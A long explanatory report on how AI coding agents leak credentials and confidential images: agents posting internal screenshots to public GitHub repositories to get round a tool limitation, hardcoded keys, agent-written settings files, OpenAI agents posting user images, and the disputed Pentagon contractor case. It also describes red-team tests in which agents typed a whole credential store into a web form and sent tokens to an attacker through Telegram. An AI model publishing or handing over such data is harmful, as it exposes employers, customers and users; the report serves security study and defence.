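It is hard to tell whether an agent made each upload, because GitHub's records show which account created a repository, and an employee-run agent uses the employee's account. Some developers may have uploaded screenshots themselves, especially with gitshot, which people can use as easily as agents can. Glow writes that every case it investigated began with a developer asking an agent to prove that a visual change worked, but it doesn't say how many of the 300 organisations those cases cover. Mynavi News notes that the upload method is known only for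 the gitshot cases, which cover about a third of the organisations.

The published figures differ slightly. The summary attached to Glow's web page gives more than 1,000 repositories, while the report gives more than 900. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives 343 organisations, which is consistent with Glow's "over 300". These differences may come from counts made on different days, and none would change the conclusions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* points out that Glow didn't name the organisations, which was fair to them but means outsiders can't check any of the cases.

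The total could be too low as well as too high. Glow could count only images that were still public and that its method could find, and it expects that more organisations have the problem.

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the numbers. GitHub has confirmed that gh couldn't attach images, and gitshot's developer built it after running into the same limitation. Anyone with a GitHub account and a coding agent can repeat the Minesweeper test. It is reasonable to conclude that agents have published internal screenshots this way at a good number of companies, but the figure of 13,000 is one company's unaudited count.

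The study can't show how likely an agent is to do this. Glow looked for public images, so it has no count of the pull requests in which agents used a private method, asked the developer or left the pictures out. There may be hundreds of thousands of those. Mynavi News notes that Glow also hasn't said whether outsiders downloaded any of the images. There is no evidence so far that anyone misused them.

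### What screenshots reveal about credentials

Glow says in its web page summary that agents exposed "secrets, PII [personal information], and live admin access". The cases in the report are less clear. They involve billing records, financial consoles and unreleased features, and none depends on a readable password or key. Glow advises companies to replace whatever is legible in the images, so it evidently thinks some may contain credentials, but it gives no count.

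A screenshot can contain a credential. Many services display a new key in full on the page that creates it, a terminal window may show a token printed by a command, and some web addresses include a token that is visible in the address bar. But most screenshots taken for a design review show buttons and layouts, and services commonly hide saved keys behind dots. Credentials are probably much rarer in these images than in the environment files and script output described in the previous section. Credentials in images would also be harder to detect, because many scanners read only text.

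PixelLeak is more useful as evidence about how agents choose a destination. It concerns the third of the four stages from a file to a finder, where the agent writes something outside the company. An agent that needs to show colleagues a long error log or a working configuration file could meet a similar obstacle and get past it by posting the file on a public page, and those files contain credentials far more often than screenshots do. It is uncertain whether agents would do this as readily, because keys have a recognisable form and models have seen many warnings about publishing them, whereas only the content of a billing screenshot shows that it is confidential.

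Exposed images are in one respect worse than exposed keys. Canceling a key makes every copy useless, but a company has no equivalent remedy when an image reveals a client's billing history or shows a competitor the company's next product. Deleting the image may also take more than one step. The agent in Glow's test linked to a specific commit so that the link would keep working if the files changed, which means that it also keeps working after somebody deletes the image from the current version.

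### GitHub's fix and the skills that can outlive it

On 1 September 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that gh could now attach images and videos directly to pull requests, issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes) and comments. A user or agent adds `--attach` and the file's name to the command that writes the text. GitHub mentions coding agents as users of the feature, "so they can show a result rather than describe it".

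The announcement presents this as a convenience and doesn't mention leaks. It came eight days before Glow began contacting companies and four weeks before the study appeared, so Glow's publication can't have prompted it. Some coverage of the study overlooked the announcement, including a Tom's Hardware article that said the command-line tool still had no such feature for private repositories.

The option removes the reason for the workaround, but only for some agents:

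- The developer must update gh to version 2.99.0 or later.
- The agent's login must have write access to the repository.
- The option doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own computers.
- At launch it accepted two kinds of login, the token that gh creates when a user signs in and the older "classic" personal access token.

The last condition, as announced, doesn't include GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which a cautious employer might give to an agent because they can be limited to particular repositories. The agents with the most carefully restricted access may therefore have been unable to use the safe method. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* records that version 2.103.2, on 23 October, left GitHub's servers to decide which credentials may attach files. Before that, gh itself seems to have refused some credentials that the servers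 would have accepted, including certain tokens that automated services use.

An agent with a current version of gh and a suitable login may still use public repositories, because updating gh doesn't change the skill the agent follows. At the software vendor, the skill included instructions to publish the screenshots. An agent following them has no reason to check for a new gh option, because the old method still works. Someone has to find the skill and either delete it or replace its upload step with `--attach`, then do the same for any copies employees have made in other projects.

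Gitshot still works for developers who installed it. Agents without a skill may also repeat the mistake, since the option isn't in the training data of models trained before September 2026. These agents would have to read the tool's help text or search to find it. The older images stay online until somebody removes them.

GitHub's new option closes one gap in one tool. Agents will still encounter other services that let people do something in a browser but give programs no way to do it, and the missing requirement in the Minesweeper test had nothing to do with screenshots. An instruction such as "never create a public repository, and ask me if you can't attach a file" would cover more cases than the new option, though an agent may not always follow it.

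### The images that OpenAI's own agents posted

Agents at OpenAI, as well as developers' agents, have put private images on public sites. In an update of 25 September 2026, the company acknowledged that agents in its research environment had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company's count of "53 instances to date", all of them unlisted links. Anyone with such a link can open the image, but it is harder to come across than a file in a public repository.

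These were experimental agents that OpenAI was training and testing, not employee-run agents in the sense used here. The images came from OpenAI's stores of training and evaluation data instead of from an employee's laptop. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* explains that OpenAI uses some consumers' data for training and evaluation after removing names and other identifying details, and that consumers can opt out. C5N's *Agentes IA de OpenAI filtraron 53 fotos de usuarios de ChatGPT* reports that most of the data the agents sent to outside services didn't come from users, and that the postings happened before OpenAI introduced new safeguards that summer.

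OpenAI called this an inappropriate use of the data and said the hosting sites had removed most of the images. It couldn't notify the users because, according to PetaPixel, its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the images to the people who supplied them. It declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them. The press accounts don't explain what the agents were trying to do, so it is unclear whether they posted the images to get past an obstacle, as the coding agents did.

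## How credentials end up in public code

Agents also publish code, and a program needs a credential to use a protected database or service. If the credential is in a file in the project folder, it can become public with the rest of the project.

### From a working file to a public repository

Suppose an employee asks an agent for a script that posts a daily count of support tickets to the team's chat, and the employee pastes the ticket system's API key into the request. The agent writes the real key into the first lines of the script, which programmers call hardcoding, then runs the script and confirms that it works. The agent could have put the key in an environment file, but that would have added a step without changing the result the employee sees.

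The agent then saves the project with Git, the program that keeps its history. The command `git add .` selects every new or changed file in the folder, `git commit` records the selection as a snapshot, and `git push` uploads the snapshot to GitHub. The project's `.gitignore` list can keep an environment file such as `.env` out of the selection, but it can't protect a key inside the script, because the employee wants to share the script. The list also has no effect on files that Git already tracks, so adding `.env` after it has been committed is too late.

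If the employee deletes the key the next day, it stays in the old snapshot, where `git log -p` will print it. GitGuardian, a secret-scanning company, planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and pointed an AI attack tool at it, according to its sponsored Help Net Security article *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). In every run in which the tool investigated, it found eight of the credentials, including an Amazon key that the next commit had removed.

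Rewriting a repository's history removes a key from that repository, but not from other people's forks. The security company Wiz reported that 65% of the 50 AI companies it examined had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, many of them in deleted forks and developers' own repositories (ITPro, *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, 2025).

When somebody makes a private repository public, its old commits become public too, including any credentials in them. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

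### A settings file that few people open

Claude Code stores commands approved with "don't ask again" in a settings file, which can also put passwords in a repository. When the program creates the file, it adds the file to the user's own ignore list, but that list stays on one computer. According to Cybernews, the list doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a repository, or a file that somebody has already committed.

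The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of them, about 1%, contained at least one real secret, though Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked. In 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was a co-author of a commit that changed the file. Claude therefore often helped commit the file, but not necessarily in the commit that added the secret.

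GitGuardian counted everything uploaded since January 2025, including files since removed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in this one kind of file, 5,343 of which worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian says it doesn't know why.

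Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, since the program excludes those it creates. GitGuardian disputes this because it checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. That is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent committed the files. Cherny also overlooks the gaps in the ignore list.

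These files also become public outside GitHub when developers publish finished code in npm, a registry of JavaScript packages that anyone can download. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials.

### How many secrets reach public GitHub

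*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 28.65 million new passwords, keys and tokens in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian scanned the commits using fixed patterns for credentials with a known format and machine learning for the rest. It then filtered out strings that only looked like credentials and repositories with abnormal leak rates.

GitGuardian improved its filter for this edition and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which lowered its 2024 count from 23.8 million secrets to about 21 million. The rise would have been only 21% from the original count, but the reprocessed data give a fairer comparison because GitGuardian applied the same filter to both years.

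The number of commits grew even faster than the number of secrets. The table uses GitGuardian's figures, with the number of commits in 2024 and the rates in the last row calculated from them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets | about 21 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33% |
| Public commits | about 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
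| Secrets per 1,000 commits | about 15.7 | about 14.8 | −6% |

The average commit therefore became slightly less likely to leak something, and the record total came from the growth in public code. Agents may have contributed much of that growth, but the total doesn't separate their commits from those written by people. It also includes credentials from hobby projects and students' exercises, not just companies. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* calls GitGuardian's figures "a vendor measurement, not a census", since they depend on what its detectors recognise and how it handles duplicates.

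### Keys in MCP configuration files

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for MCP servers. That is less than 0.1% of the year's total, but MCP was new, and the files show how documentation can spread a bad habit. According to GitGuardian, popular set-up guides tell users to put the key directly in the configuration file, and some Postgres examples include a full database connection string with the username and password. A developer who follows the guide and then commits the whole folder, both ordinary steps, publishes the key.

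GitGuardian verified that 2,117 of the 24,008 credentials (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may have expired, but the number of usable credentials was probably higher than 2,117, because a scanner often can't check a credential, for example when it opens a database that is reachable only from inside a company. Google API keys were the most common type among the valid credentials, at 19.2%, followed by Postgres connection strings at 14%. The Postgres strings are probably the more serious leaks, because they may give access to a company's own data.

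### What the 3.2% leak rate measures

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line in the description that names Claude as co-author. There were 22 such commits in January and 2.16 million in December.

The percentages seem to be secrets per 100 commits, although they are worded as the share of commits that leaked. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48 per 100, which matches the baseline. Claude Code's commits were 0.4% of the total and accounted for 0.9% of the leaks, which gives about 3.3 per 100. One commit can contain several secrets, so the share of commits that leaked anything is presumably lower in both groups.

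The annual figure also conflicts with the monthly ones. GitGuardian's annual average of 3.2% is higher than its peak monthly rate, which was 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) in August. December had more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits and a rate of 13 per 1,000, so the average should be about 2.6% at most. The annual and monthly figures may count different things, such as all secrets and distinct ones, but GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. It also describes the baseline as all commits in one place and as human-only commits in another.

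By December the rate was 13 per 1,000, which GitGuardian described as "effectively matching the human baseline". "Twice the baseline" is therefore at best an average for 2025, and was already out of date when GitGuardian published it in March 2026.

GitGuardian links the improvement to the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the rate had peaked in July and August, and SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) dates the convergence to around September. The release therefore can't easily explain the start of the decline. Claude Code's user base was also changing quickly, and an influx of experienced developers could have lowered the rate even if the tool had stayed the same.

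### Why the gap doesn't show that the agent caused the leaks

People who used Claude Code in 2025 may have differed from other developers in ways that affect leaks. They may have been more likely to start new projects, where developers have to connect a database and several services in the first few days, than to maintain old ones whose credentials were already stored safely. Some were probably new to programming. GitGuardian says 54% of developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, but it doesn't say how many of them used an agent.

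From April, Claude Code's commits also averaged about twice as many lines as the baseline. If they contained twice as many secrets, the rate per line was about the same, and the higher rate per commit may reflect only that agents saved more work at once. GitGuardian contradicts itself on whether this difference lasted, writing both that commit sizes evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code's commits remained larger. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), which used matched human-written code, found that commits involving AI were smaller, so larger commits aren't a general feature of AI-assisted work.

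A better test would follow the same projects before and after they adopted an agent and compare them with similar projects that did not adopt one. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used this design to study how agents affect development speed and code quality. GitGuardian could presumably study leaks the same way with its existing data.

The co-author line is also an imperfect label. It shows that Claude Code took part in a commit, but the human may have typed the key. Developers can turn the line off, which puts some agent-written commits in the baseline. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which used similar records to identify AI-written commits, acknowledges that this method misses some AI-assisted changes. If agents do leak more, the missing labels would make the gap look smaller than it is.

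In its summary of the report, GitGuardian writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept, edit or push and can override an agent's warnings. This caution is fair, but GitGuardian gives no data on how often a person looked at the commits that leaked. Many users approve each commit. Others let the agent commit and push by itself, so their control consists mainly of having chosen that setting.

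Rates from 2025 may not apply to current agents, which do far more of the work. According to GitHub figures cited in Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo*, agents opened over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

### The risk over twenty commits

A low leak rate per commit can add up over a project. If each commit leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n commits leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 20 commits, this is 1 − 0.968^20, or about 48%, at a 3.2% rate and about 26% at the 1.5% baseline.

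Even if 3.2% were the true share of leaking commits, these results would be too high for a typical project, because leaks cluster. A developer who hardcodes one key is likely to hardcode the next, while one whose company supplies credentials through a secure service may never leak any. In a study of private code, Apiiro (2022) found that, on average, 9.6% of the developers who inserted secrets accounted for more than half of an organisation's secrets. GitGuardian found a similar pattern among 13 consulting firms, whose associated developers leaked 1,834 secrets that it classed as critical or highly sensitive. Five of the firms accounted for 72% of the incidents.

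The table shows how much this can matter. The last row uses invented rates with the same 3.2% average:

| Assumption about each commit | Chance of at least one leak in 20 commits |
|---|---|
| Everyone leaks in 3.2% of commits | 48% |
| Everyone leaks in 1.5% of commits | 26% |
| Everyone leaks in 1.3% of commits, Claude Code's rate in December 2025 | 23% |
| A fifth of developers leak in 12% of commits, the rest in 1% | 33% |

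In the last case, a careless developer has a 92% chance of at least one leak and a careful one has an 18% chance. Neither is close to 48%, so an employer can't use the average to judge a particular team. The chance falls further if 3.2% is the number of secrets per 100 commits, not the share of commits that leak. If each leaking commit contained two secrets on average, only 1.6% of commits would leak, and the chance of at least one leak in 20 independent commits would be about 28%.

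### Staff who publish code without being developers

Agents let people outside engineering write and publish software. CybelAngel's *AI Coding Tools and Public Repository Data Leaks* (2026) describes sales staff who automate finding customers, customer success teams who write scripts to process client data, and human resources and finance staff who automate their reports. These employees often have access to valuable data, but many have never learned why a password shouldn't be in a script.

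A sales manager might give an agent a token for the customer database and ask for a page that ranks this month's leads. The agent writes the token into the code. When the manager asks how to share the page with the team, the agent suggests a GitHub repository and creates one under the manager's personal account. If the repository is public, anyone can read the token. On an engineering team, a colleague would probably have reviewed the code, and there might have been a rule against public repositories. The manager's project has neither safeguard, and the company may not know that the account exists.

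CybelAngel says that agents routinely suggest creating a repository as a first step and that personal projects are often public by default. It adds that these repositories can also contain customer records used as test data, which secret scanners aren't designed to find. Its claim that GitHub's scanning works only if developers follow a managed process is less convincing, because GitHub also checks uploads to public repositories from personal accounts. That check would stop some well-known kinds of key, but not an ordinary password.

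The evidence that such leaks are increasing is weak. CybelAngel says that its reports of serious exposures rose from late 2025 to their highest level in the first quarter of 2026, and it attributes the growth directly to AI-written code. It gives no counts, and it doesn't explain how it determined that an AI model had written the code or which department the author worked in. More clients could also have produced more reports. CybelAngel sells monitoring of public code, so it benefits if companies believe that their sales staff are publishing secrets.

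Employees outside engineering could plausibly leak credentials in public code through AI agents, since this requires nothing that agents don't already do for developers. But nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often it happens, and GitGuardian's figures don't record people's jobs. GitGuardian (2026) suggests in its press release that less experienced developers may ignore an agent's warnings, but it gives no data on this.

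These employees may also be harder to warn. GitGuardian emails the author of a public commit when it detects a secret in it, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. A sales manager who doesn't know what a commit is could easily mistake the alert for spam.

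## How credentials reach outside websites, cloud storage and personal accounts

Researchers can measure leaks in public code because anyone can search GitHub. An agent can also type a credential into a website, export it to cloud storage that the company doesn't own, or pass it through an employee's personal AI or chat account. Outsiders can rarely search those places, so the evidence on these leaks is mainly small tests, vendors' usage data and one disputed news report.

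### Typing a credential into a web form

An agent can fill in a web form by controlling a browser or by sending the same data from the command line. The site's owner receives whatever is in the fields, and often stores it in a database and emails a copy to staff. Some pages send text while the user is still typing, so clearing a field before submitting the form may be too late.

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by Okta, which sells login-management software. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that works with models from different providers. For one test, Okta built a website for an invented pie business, with an enquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent's standing instructions mentioned that it had a tool for managing credentials, but its task was only to complete the form. It entered its whole credential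 store in the email field as a comma-separated string, which included passwords, API keys and GitHub personal access tokens.

The agent was running dolphin-mistral:7b, a model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The model is also "uncensored", meaning it lacks the usual training to refuse certain requests.

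A model this small may have failed to work out which of the available values to put in the field. The missing safeguards seem a less likely cause, because refusal training mainly teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and filling in an enquiry form isn't one. Running the same form with a small model that has safeguards, and with a large one that doesn't, would help show which explanation is right. Kirk and Daly report neither comparison, and they don't say how often they ran the test.

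The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent running a leading commercial model would make this mistake. It is better evidence about OpenClaw, because nothing between the model and the website stopped a list of passwords from going into an email field. A better model would presumably make the mistake less often, but it would have the same access. Many real forms would reject the list as an invalid email address, though a comments box would accept it.

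The test also matters for companies that run a model on their own computers to keep credentials away from a provider. If they choose a very small model, they may reduce the risk of disclosing credentials to the provider but increase the risk that the agent discloses them elsewhere.

### What other agents did in Okta's tests

In another test with no attacker, a user asked OpenClaw to set up a scheduled job on X, and the agent asked for the user's X login in Telegram, the messaging app the user was controlling it from. Chats with Telegram bots aren't end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram could read the password, as could anyone else with access to the chat. OpenClaw supports delegated logins for some services, which reduce the need to send passwords this way.

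In another test, the user asked for the renewal token of a test Gmail account. The agent posted it in Telegram, then warned that this was unsafe and that the user should revoke the token. The assistant in the NordLayer case also recognised its mistake only afterwards. A warning after the disclosure is still useful if somebody acts on it.

Agents also used logins in ways their users might not expect. One agent, asked to search X, opened a separate browser that wasn't signed in, then accepted a suggestion to copy the login cookies from the signed-in browser. The attempt failed for technical reasons. Login cookies are credentials because a browser that has them can often use the account without a password.

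Two tests with Anthropic's Claude models did involve an attacker:

- With Sonnet 4.5, the testers told the agent to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. The user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items in Keychain, the Mac's built-in password store. The agent retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to the attacker through a Telegram bot.
- With Sonnet 4.6, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. They asked the agent to show a login token in the computer's terminal window, instead of in the chat, for security. The agent agreed. They then reset it, so that it no longer remembered displaying the token, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent the picture, with the token in it, to the chat.

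The second attack worked because the agent judged each request separately, and a request for a screenshot looks harmless to an agent that doesn't know what is on the screen. A token could leak the same way by accident if an employee away from their computer asks for a screenshot to check on a job while the token is still visible.

The agents didn't always comply. One had working credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. Another wouldn't explain how a program stores a session token until the testers pointed out that this was public information. Kirk and Daly call the behaviour unpredictable, which seems fair. But they describe selected episodes, so nobody can calculate a leak rate from their account. They also conclude that companies like Okta are well placed to manage agents' access.

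### Who owns a storage bucket, and who can read it

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google store files in containers called buckets. A bucket belongs to the cloud account or project where it was created, and whoever administers that account can delete the files and decide who can read them.

An employee's laptop may hold logins to both the company's cloud account and a personal one. If a command doesn't specify which to use, the provider's tool normally uses the default. An agent creating a bucket called `acme-reports` for Acme may therefore put it in the employee's personal account, and the name won't reveal the mistake. The same confusion of accounts put internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' names.

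Who owns the bucket and who can read it are separate matters:

| Owner of the bucket | Only approved accounts can read it | Anyone can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Normal use | The files are exposed, but the company can close the bucket and check whatever access records it kept |
| The employee | The company no longer controls the files, and the employee may still have them after leaving | The files are exposed, and the company needs help from the employee or the cloud provider to close the bucket |

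New Amazon storage buckets are normally private, and since April 2023 Amazon has also blocked public access to them by default. To make one public, somebody has to switch off the block and then add a rule that lets everyone read the files. An agent with administrator permissions can do both from the command line. It might do so to clear the error when a colleague can't open a report.

A signed link is safer, but easier to overlook. The agent uses its cloud login to generate a web address that opens one file for anyone who has it until the link expires, which can take up to seven days on Amazon's service. The bucket stays private, so a search for public buckets won't detect the exposure. The link is a limited credential, and an agent that pastes it into a public page exposes the file.

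Similarly, if an agent changes an online document's setting to "anyone with the link", the document stays in the company's storage, but people outside the company can open it. Anyone who receives the link, even if it was forwarded to them, can then read any password in the document.

### How a database export leaves the company

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to send last quarter's orders to an outside consultant. The company keeps the orders in a database on Google's cloud, and the analyst has a personal bucket there. The agent could proceed as follows:

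1. It runs `gcloud sql export sql`, a command that asks Google to export a database, and gives the personal bucket as the destination.
2. Google checks whether the company's database service may write to that bucket. If it may not, the agent can grant permission with the analyst's personal login, because the analyst owns the bucket.
3. Google's computers write the export directly to the bucket.
4. The agent creates a signed link and sends it to the consultant.

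The data leaves the company's control at step 3, before anyone shares a link. It doesn't pass through the laptop, so software monitoring the laptop for large uploads would detect only a few short commands. The company could still detect the export through Google's cloud alerts.

An export can contain credentials even if the request was only about orders. Many business applications store access tokens for their customers' other services, for example so that they can add a delivery date to a customer's calendar. Exporting the whole database includes any tokens stored there, while exporting only the orders table probably doesn't. If an export exposes these tokens, the company may have to ask the affected customers to reconnect their accounts.

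There is little evidence of how often employees' agents export data to the wrong cloud storage bucket. IBM (2026) found that cloud misconfigurations were a cause of 27% of the breaches in which somebody attacked a company's AI models or applications, but that figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

### Working through a personal AI account

When an employee signs in to a coding agent with a personal subscription, the agent can reach the same files and company logins as it could through a business account. But the employer loses any controls it applies through the business account, such as limits on what the agent may do and central records of its sessions. The employee may also be able to open the conversations on their phone and home computer, and keeps them after changing jobs.

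The most serious public allegation about such an account is that an Accenture contractor connected a personal Claude Code account to a Defense Department system, which Wired reported on 29 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) attributes the allegation to Wired's unnamed sources. According to them, the contractor wanted the agent to write code and start cloud servers, and the login details gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login security checks. The agent allegedly ran on the network for two months before anyone discovered it.

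According to the same sources, an outside website that Wired didn't name apparently received a map of the network from the agent, along with passwords and the contractor's own login details. The network was NIPRNet, which connects to the internet and which the Pentagon uses for unclassified information. According to the report, several intelligence agencies used the system, which held information that was restricted but not classified. Wired found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system.

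Accenture says that it met its legal and contractual obligations and that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that Accenture didn't name the investigators. Accenture also didn't make clear whether it denies that the contractor connected the agent at all. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems.

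TechRadar describes the credential leak as confirmed, which is more definite than the evidence allows. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, uses the word "appears" when describing the leak. The two months refer to how long the agent allegedly had access. It may have sent the credentials once or many times, and the reports don't say when.

It is also unclear why an agent would have sent them. According to IBTimes UK, Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had flagged the website as high-risk. The site had a flaw that could let attackers give a coding agent instructions and steal credentials. No public evidence shows that anyone used the flaw, but if someone did, this was an attack and not an unintended leak. NIST catalogues software flaws, so the "website" may well have been an online tool that the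 agent used for its work. If so, the agent could have sent the credentials in an ordinary request.

The agent's session records and the network's traffic logs could probably settle much of this. But some of the session records may be in the contractor's personal account, where Accenture and the Pentagon can't simply retrieve them. Wired's sources also said Accenture failed to report the incident within the required 72 hours, though IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established whether the reporting rule applied.

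### How much AI use at work goes through personal accounts

Several companies have published figures on personal accounts and unapproved AI tools, but the companies counted different things. Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software, used a browser extension to identify the account behind each use of an AI website. Its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) uses 2025 data from hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* gives a figure from Netskope, another security company, and Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, summarises one from the internet company Akamai.

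IBM studied "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. Its announcement omits the main figure on shadow AI, but ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports it from the full study.

| Publisher | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | Use of Gemini through personal accounts | 24.9% |
| Cyberhaven | Use of ChatGPT through personal accounts | 32.3% |
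| Cyberhaven | Use of Claude through personal accounts | 58.2% |
| Cyberhaven | Use of Perplexity, an AI search service, through personal accounts | 60.9% |
| Netskope, reported by ITPro | Generative AI users who use a personal account for some or all of their use | 47% |
| Akamai, reported by Gomez | Workplace AI conversations in personal accounts | Nearly half |
| IBM, reported by ComplexDiscovery | Breached organisations with a security incident involving shadow AI | 43% |

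The share of use that is personal can be very different from the share of employees who use personal accounts. If nine employees each use a company account ten times a week and a tenth uses a personal account 90 times, half of the use is personal, but only one employee in ten uses a personal account. Cyberhaven confuses the two in its own summary, where it says that a third of employees use personal accounts, and on its web page for the report, where it reports 58% of Claude use as "58% of Claude users".

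Cyberhaven's percentages also come from the browser, while coding agents such as Claude Code usually run in a terminal or a code editor. The figure for Claude therefore doesn't show how many developers run Claude Code on a personal subscription. This gap matters because AI use outside the browser has grown. Cyberhaven's update, the *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), found that the share of developers using coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December 2025 to 60.5% in May 2026, then fell to 55.5% in June. The number of people using Claude's desktop program grew more than thirteenfold from a small base between January and June. Such programs can read local files, where many credentials are, but the update has no new figure for personal accounts.

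None of these percentages measures leaked credentials. Cyberhaven found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involved data that its customers had marked as sensitive. It left out customers who mark everything as sensitive. Its examples include health, financial and customer data, but not passwords or keys. Netskope does mention credentials among the data in insider incidents involving personal apps.

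IBM's 43% is even weaker evidence about ordinary companies. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research for IBM, studied 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The figure was 20% a year earlier, but Ponemon studies a different, non-random group each year, so some of the increase may come from the choice of companies. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of security incidents instead of organisations.

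The definition of shadow AI also leaves it unclear whether an employee who uses an approved tool through a personal account counts. That depends on whether the employer approved the tool or only the business account. The number is easy to confuse with a survey result in ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, which is based on what 6,500 people in seven countries said about their own behaviour.

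In IBM's study, 49% of shadow AI incidents led to the loss or compromise of data. The study doesn't separate employee-run agents from chatbots, where the employee has to paste in the data. The companies studied may also have missed incidents of both kinds, because only 29% of them regularly checked for unapproved AI.

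## Detecting a leak from its content and from the agent's behaviour

A company can search files and outgoing traffic for strings that look like credentials. It can also monitor employees' laptops for a suspicious series of actions, such as an agent opening a password file and then uploading something. A search works no matter who published the credential, but only on text the company can read. Monitoring can catch a leak hidden in an image or an archive, but agents take many of the same actions during ordinary work.

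### How a scanner recognises a credential

Secret scanning is an automated search of text for strings that look like credentials. Credentials with a fixed format are the easiest to find. Amazon's access key IDs, for example, consist of four characters, often AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A set of rules in Debian's source archive for Gitleaks, a free scanner, describes this format as a regular expression, which is a pattern that a program can compare with text.

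Other credentials have no distinctive beginning. Amazon's secret access key, which a program uses together with the key ID, is just 40 letters, digits and symbols. Scanners therefore also measure how random a string looks, usually by its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum includes each different character once. The result is in bits per character.

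The word "password" has eight characters. The letter s appears twice and six other letters appear once each:

H = −(2/8) log₂(2/8) − 6 × (1/8) log₂(1/8) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75

The invented key "q7Zt2LmX9vRb4KdW" has 16 characters, all different:

H = −16 × (1/16) log₂(1/16) = 4

The Debian rules set a minimum of 3.2 for Amazon's key IDs. With that minimum, a scanner would ignore "password" and keep the invented key as a candidate.

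Entropy is only a rough guide, because a string of n characters can't score above log₂ n. An eight-character password scores at most 3, so a minimum score of 3.2 would exclude every password of that length, however random. Many harmless strings also score highly, including Git commit hashes.

Nearby words help separate the two. The Debian rule for secret access keys matches a 40-character string only if it follows a name containing "aws", as it would in a settings file. A Gitleaks configuration from Leipzig University uses the words "auth", "password" and "token", with a minimum entropy of only 1.0. Almost any word would meet that minimum, so the rule depends on its other conditions.

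The last check is whether the credential works. GitHub's *Validity checks* explains that GitHub sends the credential to the service that issued it, usually in a read-only request, and marks it as active, inactive or unknown. An active result confirms that the string is a real credential, but a string marked unknown isn't safe to ignore. According to GitGuardian, a company that acts only on credentials confirmed as valid would miss 46% of the critical ones.

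### How much scanners miss

A detector's recall is the share of real leaks that it detects, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

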